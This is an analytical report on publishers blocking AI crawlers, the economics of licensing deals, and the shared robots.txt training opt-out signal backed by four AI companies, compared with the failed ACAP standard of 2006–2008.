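Developers at Bay City News, a nonprofit that covers the San Francisco Bay Area, could not see the bots at first, because the site's analytics count only visitors whose browsers run scripts. Nakashima (2026) reports in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* that bots disregarded the site's robots.txt and that the organisation then found a way to block them. The site had little to lose by blocking them, since the organisation's technical arm, Bay City News Labs, found that people clicked through from AI chatbots' summaries only 0.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% for appearances in Google search.

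| Publisher | How it refuses bots | AI companies that pay | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | Allowlist in robots.txt since May 2026 | OpenAI, through parent company News Corp | The deal, by two years |
| Reuters | Allowlist in robots.txt since May 2026, with some enforcement at the server | Microsoft and Meta, among others | The deals |
| People Inc. | Block through Cloudflare since July 2025, allowlist since early 2026 | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI's deal came before the block, Microsoft's four months after |
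| Bay City News | Block, reported in November 2026 | None known | No deal |

### Did blocking bring the money?

People Inc. has the best case for saying that blocking crawlers brought AI companies into negotiations. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, told The Publisher Newsletter that OpenAI was paying but "nobody else really is", and that the company started getting calls after it began blocking in early July 2025. On 4 November 2025, People Inc. announced that it had joined Microsoft's marketplace, where AI products pay for content by use. Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025) quotes Vogel contrasting this "a la carte" arrangement with OpenAI's lump sum. On the day of the announcement, he told investors that blocking had "brought almost everyone" to the table.

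Vogel was defending his own strategy to shareholders, so his account needs support from elsewhere, and there is some. A newspaper that refuses a training crawler withholds text that may already be in an archive, but an assistant that answers questions about this week's news needs this week's pages, which a network block withholds immediately. Blocking should therefore create bargaining power mainly over fresh content, if it creates any. Consistent with this, Microsoft's first buyer was its Copilot assistant.

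But Microsoft was recruiting major publishers at the time anyway. Gannett, the owner of *USA Today*, also joined the marketplace, but it had endorsed Cloudflare's new default too, so neither case shows whether Microsoft would have paid a large publisher that left its pages open. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million, came two years before the Dow Jones allowlist, so a publisher can get paid without one. News Corp also threatens to sue. Its chief executive told CNBC that the company will try to persuade AI firms to pay, "or we'll sue you".

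The revenue figures are also inconclusive. *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's licensing revenue rose 49%, or about $17 million, to $52.7 million. But that revenue also includes income from Apple News+ and other syndication partners, which partly explained its growth a year earlier. The company is also building data feeds that give AI partners clean text with publishing details, according to *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A developer might pay for such a feed because it works better than scraping, whether or not the publisher blocks crawlers.

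Condé Nast is even harder to interpret. It backed Cloudflare's default in July 2025, and *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year agreement in November 2026. Nearly seventeen months passed between the two, and in that time Meta also signed publishers that relied on other methods.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of when similar publishers blocked crawlers and when they won deals, which would be a useful test of whether blocking helped. On current evidence, blocking probably strengthened publishers that AI companies already wanted to deal with. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, told Digiday that publishers had no leverage until Cloudflare acted, and several others said that scraping had eased.

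Blocking has not worked on Google. Fortune (2025) reported that Vogel called Google "the worst guy" in September 2025 for refusing to pay publishers. *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that People Inc. still admitted Google's crawler in August 2026 because Vogel considered the exchange worthwhile despite falling search traffic. A publisher loses little by blocking a company that sends it few readers, but that company also has the least to offer in return.

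Small outlets have the opposite problem. Bay City News Labs writes that independent publishers have "no seat at the table" and describes blocking as a prisoner's dilemma. As with leaving Google's AI Overviews, an outlet that blocks alone gains little. Even if no other outlet covers the town council, its stories may be worth less to an AI company than the cost of negotiating for them. Collective licences could spread that cost over many publishers. Guaglione (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo became the first customer of one such licence, which pays publishers for content used in AI search, in November 2026.

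Licensing deals don't necessarily bring readers back either. TollBit found that click-through rates from AI applications to sites with such deals fell from 8.8% to 1.33% during 2025, Digiday reports. The 1.33% rate was still about five times the 0.27% average for all sites in the last quarter.

Reuters's head of agency, Alphonse Hardel, told Digiday that the savings from reduced automated traffic had nearly covered what Reuters pays the company that blocks bots for it. Reuters uses robots.txt but also blocks some bots at the server, so this is not strong evidence that unenforced rules constrain crawlers. The savings could come from either method, since sending a refusal costs far less than sending an article.

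### What gets through

TollBit's co-founder, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday that most sites can afford only one security provider, while AI companies can switch between dozens of scraping tools. The scraper may also be a separate business that resells the text. Lindsay Van Kirk, a senior vice president at People Inc., says blocking is still worthwhile because it adds two seconds to most scrapers' requests and forces some to rent home internet connections.

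The delay alone achieves little. Two extra seconds on each of a million pages adds up to 23 days for a scraper that loads one page at a time, but about 33 minutes for one that loads a thousand at once. Scraping through home connections costs more. At an assumed price of $3 per gigabyte and 100 kilobytes per page, a million pages would cost $300. That would be negligible for a large AI company but might matter to a reseller with thin margins, especially if failed attempts multiplied the bill.

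A law could reduce the number of crawlers that disguise themselves. In 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would require bots to disclose their identity and purpose. *Stop the bad bots* (2026), a commentary supporting the bill, says that many of the worst offenders come from China and other countries, where an American disclosure rule would be hard to enforce. The bill would do more to restrain American companies that buy from these scrapers if it also applied to buyers.

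### Who else gets shut out

Some publishers also limit access by the Internet Archive, the nonprofit that runs the Wayback Machine, because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from its copies of web pages. Nieman Lab's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) found such limits at sites across the United States, many owned by five of the country's seven largest local newspaper companies. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* had already limited the archive's access.

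The publishers' reasoning is sound, since developers can recover refused pages from archives. But, as Techdirt objects, the public loses a record of local news, often in places with little other coverage. Some of the rules also have no effect. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, told Nieman Lab that it does not use several of the bot names associated with it, including one that publishers disallow. The count of 340 sites is therefore a better measure of how many sites intend to block the archive than of how many pages are missing from it.

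Refusing archive crawlers also hurts researchers, including those who study opt-outs. Zhao and Berman used archived robots.txt files to date newspapers' refusals, and Lawenda used archived copies to show when Shoptet changed its customers' files. If more sites refuse archives, it will be harder to establish who opted out and when.

Blocking also affects people who use AI agents. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), quoting The Verge, describes sites turning away assistants that visit on a user's behalf. Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* argues that a site that refuses such tools is trying to control how people read it, as well as keep out mass scrapers. Whether one accepts this depends largely on whether an assistant resembles a browser, a question that also divides OpenAI and Anthropic over robots.txt. Lee and Becker concede that systems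 built on identifying visitors may work only for users "who can afford to be identifiable".

Blocking takes work as well. People Inc. broke its email syndication for about five minutes when it switched to an allowlist, because it had forgotten that its partners' systems check links before publishing. Time, the magazine publisher, approves about 70 bots, some of which keep its site running. Reuters spent two years monitoring bots before deciding which it could refuse without losing revenue. A volunteer who runs a local history site has neither the data nor the time for this, and will probably accept whatever default the host or network sets.

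Many sites use Cloudflare's network, so Cloudflare decides what "block training" means for them. Between July and September 2026, it announced that the setting would start blocking Googlebot, then that it would not. An owner who never opened the settings page would have had no part in either decision.

Cloudflare also profits from the problem. It sells bot protection, runs a payment system for crawlers, decides which bots count as Verified and, as Lee and Becker mention in passing, rents computing to developers who build bots. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, nonetheless often says that the company has "no dog in the fight", according to Digiday. He and his wife own a newspaper in Utah, and pleas from larger publishers that were already customers prompted the company to act, according to Local News Initiative's *This tech CEO wants to save local news from the AI onslaught* (2025). A publisher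 that moves from robots.txt to Cloudflare has to trust a company that does business with both sides instead of trusting every crawler operator.

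## The shared training opt-out that four AI companies have backed

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would honour one shared robots.txt signal for refusing AI training. No court or regulator had ordered them to adopt it, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. In 2008, Google turned down a permission standard that publishers had written for search engines. Comparing the two cases gives some idea of when large companies accept an opt-out that nobody enforces.

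### One name for every company

The signal comes from a short specification that Kevin Kelley, a technical lead for standards at Anthropic, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that day. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces its example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This is an ordinary robots.txt group, except that the User-Agent line names a use instead of a crawler. The longest matching rule still applies, so this owner accepts training on the press kit and refuses it everywhere else. Software that doesn't recognize the name skips the group, as it would skip one for an unfamiliar bot. *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026) reports that Kelley chose the double underscore because some software matches names loosely, and the prefix makes an accidental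 match unlikely.

One such group would apply to every company that agrees to read it, including companies that join later, so the imaginary magazine would not have to name each company's crawlers.

Site owners could easily think they have opted out of training when they have not. An asterisk group does not cover the signal, so a site that blocks all bots this way has still expressed no preference about training. A rule against GPTBot does not count as a refusal under the shared signal either. Kelley acknowledges that no robots.txt file published before the draft expresses a preference under it (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

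The signal also covers only what a company does with a page after fetching it, so a training crawler can load the whole site and still comply. The magazine would still pay for that traffic, and it could not tell from its server logs whether anyone had honoured the request. On Liu and colleagues' closed test sites, anyone with the logs could see a compliant crawler read robots.txt and leave. A site that replaced its GPTBot rule with the shared signal would lose the ability to check whether its refusal was being followed. It can keep the rule, though, since OpenAI says the existing crawler rules will continue to apply.

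### The IETF's own drafts

Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* has no formal standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft. Cooper notes that individuals submit more than a thousand such drafts a year. The IETF's AI Preferences working group, which began nearly two years ago, had already adopted two drafts of its own.

The August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) lets an owner state preferences about two uses of a work, AI training and search. It defines AI training as using the work to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. Kelley's signal borrows the group's definition of training. Each preference can be "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown", and a company that receives one "has a choice whether to follow" it.

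The attachment draft sets out how to connect those preferences to web pages. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a new kind of line in robots.txt, or a header sent with each page:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Here the asterisk does apply the preference to every crawler without a group of its own. The magazine has a separate group for OAI-SearchBot, so it would have to repeat the Content-Usage line there. Kelley's version needs only one group. It also works with more existing software, because Google's parser, for example, drops lines it does not recognise. Cooper considers this compatibility its main advantage. Under the attachment draft, a new refusal does not apply to pages that a crawler fetched before it read the updated file.

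The working group has found other uses of content harder to define. Its July 2025 vocabulary had an "AI Use" category, which the August 2026 version dropped. Cooper reports that the group has nearly agreed on training and provisionally agreed on search, but that discussions about live retrieval and related uses remain contentious.

### What each company promised

Because the four companies already offered other controls, the shared signal has a different scope at each of them:

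| Company | When support begins | What the shared signal refuses | How to refuse use in AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training | A separate preference for each page |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training of Gemini models, and use of the site's pages in Gemini app answers | For AI Overviews, the Search Console setting |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" | Disallow OAI-SearchBot, though ChatGPT-User may still load pages |
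| Anthropic | Work has started, no date given | Training | Disallow Claude-User and Anthropic's search crawler |

Google will treat a refusal through the shared signal as a block on Google-Extended, unless the file mentions Google-Extended separately. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding (giving a model web pages to draw on while it answers). A publisher that refuses training this way will therefore also stop the Gemini app from citing its pages. A separate rule allowing Google-Extended would override the signal, because Google would treat it as more specific, but it would also permit training again. Sasson finds no way in Google's documentation to refuse training and keep grounding. The UK regulator ordered Google to undo a similar but larger tie in search.

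Microsoft has separate preferences for training and grounding. Grounding is allowed by default, and an intermediate value, DisallowExtended, allows a page to be used in Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but not in the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Site owners can also set the training preference for a single page, and that setting overrides robots.txt for the page.

The companies have not agreed on what to do when instructions conflict. At Google, a specific permission for Google-Extended overrides a general refusal. Under the vocabulary draft, the most restrictive preference applies when several conflict. OpenAI has not explained which instruction it follows if a site refuses training through the shared signal but allows GPTBot.

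Microsoft will retire its older AI opt-out on 1 March 2027. The opt-out relies on two tags, NoArchive and NoCache, which Microsoft has read as AI controls since 2023. NoArchive began as a way to ask search engines not to show a stored copy of a page, according to *Explaining noarchive* (Rijo, 2026). Sasson and Rijo give the 1 March date, but *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says both tags stop counting on 1 February. According to the timeline summarised in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026), Microsoft starts honouring the new preferences on 1 February, and sites that still rely on the old tags have until 1 March.

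Some sites could lose their protection before March, though. Once Microsoft detects either new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on all of that site's pages. From 15 December 2026, owners still using the old tags can record a temporary grounding preference, which expires on 30 September 2027. An owner who added NoArchive in 2023 and does nothing further will lose that opt-out. Companies that honour a signal voluntarily can also decide when to stop, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew its promise about ChatGPT-User.

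Meta has not committed to the shared signal. According to Abu-Fadel, its spokesperson Andy Stone posted on X that Meta firmly supports letting publishers state what they want done with their work. Technical SEO News, which published Sasson's article, describes new commercial terms, due on 30 October, that would let Meta crawl the sites of businesses that use its products and train on them. *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Meta postponed the change by a month after publishers objected together. Under such terms, a newspaper with a Facebook page might have agreed to crawling and training that it refuses in its robots.txt file. The agreement could make that refusal irrelevant, because under the vocabulary draft a contract permitting a use would probably override a stated preference against it.

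### What the signal leaves out

Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market, and Cooper argues that they missed an opportunity to let sites allow search and refuse training in one place. The omission matters because the vocabulary draft defines search as directing people to pages through links and short excerpts, and excludes summaries. A publisher that allowed only "search" would therefore not have agreed to AI Overviews.

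The signal also does not cover live retrieval, because reading a page to answer a question does not change the model's parameters. A publisher can refuse training at all four companies and still have an article appear in a chatbot's answer the day it is published.

The companies have not promised to apply the signal to data they obtain from others, so they can still buy pages from outside scrapers or use Common Crawl's archive. Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, a company that represents independent publishers, called the signal "window dressing" partly for this reason. Honouring the signal in Common Crawl's archive would be feasible, since Fan and colleagues used sites' current refusals to filter a dataset built from it, with almost no loss of general knowledge in a small model.

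Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, objects that the draft permits training unless the owner opts out. When an owner does not opt out, the draft leaves the preference unstated, and the vocabulary draft takes no position on what a company should do then. But companies already train on pages whose owners have expressed no preference, so Springer is right in practice. Adding a new name to robots.txt also does not help the many artists who had never heard of the file.

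Springer also objected that companies had backed a draft before the IETF had reviewed it, calling this "the antithesis" of the standards process. The complaint is fair, especially as the working group already had another draft on the same subject, co-written by a Google employee. Yet robots.txt itself spread by consensus among crawler developers, 28 years before it became a formal standard. Cooper thinks the new signal could likewise become the usual way to refuse training, whatever the IETF decides.

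### The companies' case

The companies give nearly the same reason for the signal, which is that it will save site owners work. Google says owners will no longer be "managing separate instructions for every AI developer", and Microsoft and OpenAI make a similar point. The signal will help, particularly for a small site that cannot track new crawler names. Even Bannister sees some value in it as one more control.

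The signal might also strengthen an owner's legal position in Europe. Because it refuses a use of the content, it would cover companies that the file does not name, which the crawler rules in the Amsterdam case did not. No court has considered a refusal in this form, however. The signal could also weaken the position of sites with only old crawler rules, because a company could argue that they have stated no preference. The vocabulary draft partly guards against this by stating that its preferences do not affect applicable law.

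OpenAI describes its support for the signal as a "voluntary effort", and on the same day it published a post titled *Fair use benefits everyone*. The timing suggests that OpenAI does not want its support read as an admission that training requires permission. At the time, it was asking Judge Stein to rule that its training on news articles was fair use.

Some critics worry that preferences will restrict too much. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (June 2026), Noble defended automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet. Search, archiving and research depend on it. A signal that refuses only training threatens those uses less than a block on crawlers does, since the page stays available to everyone.

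### The permission standard that search engines declined

Publishers had tried to extend robots.txt twenty years earlier. The World Association of Newspapers, the European Publishers Council and the International Publishers Association announced the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP) at the Frankfurt Book Fair in October 2006. ACAP was meant to let publishers attach more detailed conditions to their pages than robots.txt allowed, in a machine-readable form that search engines could follow without a lawyer interpreting it.

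Publishers piloted ACAP in 2007 and released the first version that November. No major search engine adopted it. In March 2008 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said, "At present it does not fit with the way our systems operate." Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN reaffirmed their support for robots.txt instead. Only Exalead, a French search company, confirmed that it would use ACAP, and it later stopped running a public search engine. In 2011 the publishers handed the project to the International Press Telecommunications Council, a news industry standards body.

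| | ACAP | Shared training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Publishers' associations | An engineer at an AI company |
| What it asks | Compliance with detailed conditions on the use of pages | A yes or no about one use |
| Change to software | Support for a new set of terms | Recognition of one more name in an existing format |
| What companies would give up | Some control over their search results | Training on pages whose owners refuse |
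| Response | One small search engine promised support | Four of the largest AI companies promised support |

Schmidt gave an engineering reason, which may have been a real obstacle. But ACAP would also have let publishers set conditions on search, Google's main business, so Google's refusal does not show which reason mattered more. Kelley's signal avoids both problems.

### Why the companies agreed this time

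The best-supported explanation is that the companies give up little by making the promise. All four already let owners refuse training, through GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Google-Extended or Microsoft's tags. The shared signal gives owners a more convenient way to refuse, so the companies lose something new only if that convenience persuades more owners to do so. The companies made no shared promise about live retrieval, and OpenAI and Google say robots.txt need not govern it when a user asks for a page. This fits the cheap-talk argument that companies honour signals when they lose little by doing so. A more charitable explanation is that retrieval is harder to define, and the working group's long disputes give it some support. Microsoft's separate grounding preference shows that a company can offer a retrieval control by itself, though owners who use it become less visible in Microsoft's AI answers.

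Cost alone doesn't explain why Meta stayed out, but the EU's Code of Practice may help. Its signatories promise to respect robots.txt as well as widely adopted machine-readable signals, and all four companies signed it while Meta did not. Three months before the announcement, the European Commission had also gained the power to impose fines. A company that must respect every widely adopted signal has reason to prefer a single simple one, especially one that its own engineers helped design. But the Code did not require anyone to adopt this particular signal, and Amazon and Mistral signed the Code but were not among the four. The Code probably did more to create demand for a common format than to force the companies to accept Kelley's format.

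Network blocking could have influenced Google and Microsoft. The shared signal arrived six weeks after Cloudflare dropped its plan to treat their mixed crawlers as training crawlers, and it suits a company that wants sites that refuse training to keep admitting its search crawler. Microsoft's announcement also provides the robots.txt control for Bing that was still pending in September. But Microsoft had treated NoArchive as a refusal since 2023, so Cloudflare may have improved the way sites opt out without gaining them a new right. Blocking is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's and Anthropic's support, because both already ran separate training crawlers that any site could refuse by name.

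Lawsuits have the weakest support as a separate cause. Copyright holders have sued all four companies, but they have also sued Meta, which is not one of the four. In February 2007 a Brussels court ruled against Google in a suit brought by Copiepresse, which represented Belgian newspapers, but a year later Google still declined ACAP, the publishers' standard. Lawsuits may have made today's companies more willing to show that owners can refuse, but no public evidence connects the lawsuits to this signal.

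These explanations are compatible. The companies could accept the promise because they gave up little by making it, European rules gave them a reason to want a common format, and Cloudflare gave the operators of mixed crawlers a reason to hurry. The timing also depended partly on the working group, which made progress on its definition of training after a meeting in late August.

The companies may not always lose so little text by honoring the signal. If hosting companies added it to half of all Czech websites, as Shoptet did with its own opt-out line for its customers, the loss of Czech text would rise from about 1.3% to 17%. This uses the simple assumptions of the invented example, in which a developer recovers two thirds of refused pages from archives. Advertisers abandoned Do Not Track after a browser turned it on by default, which could have made refusal common. If the four companies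 keep their promise after a large platform switches this signal on for its customers, that will be much better evidence that the opt-out constrains them than their announcement is.
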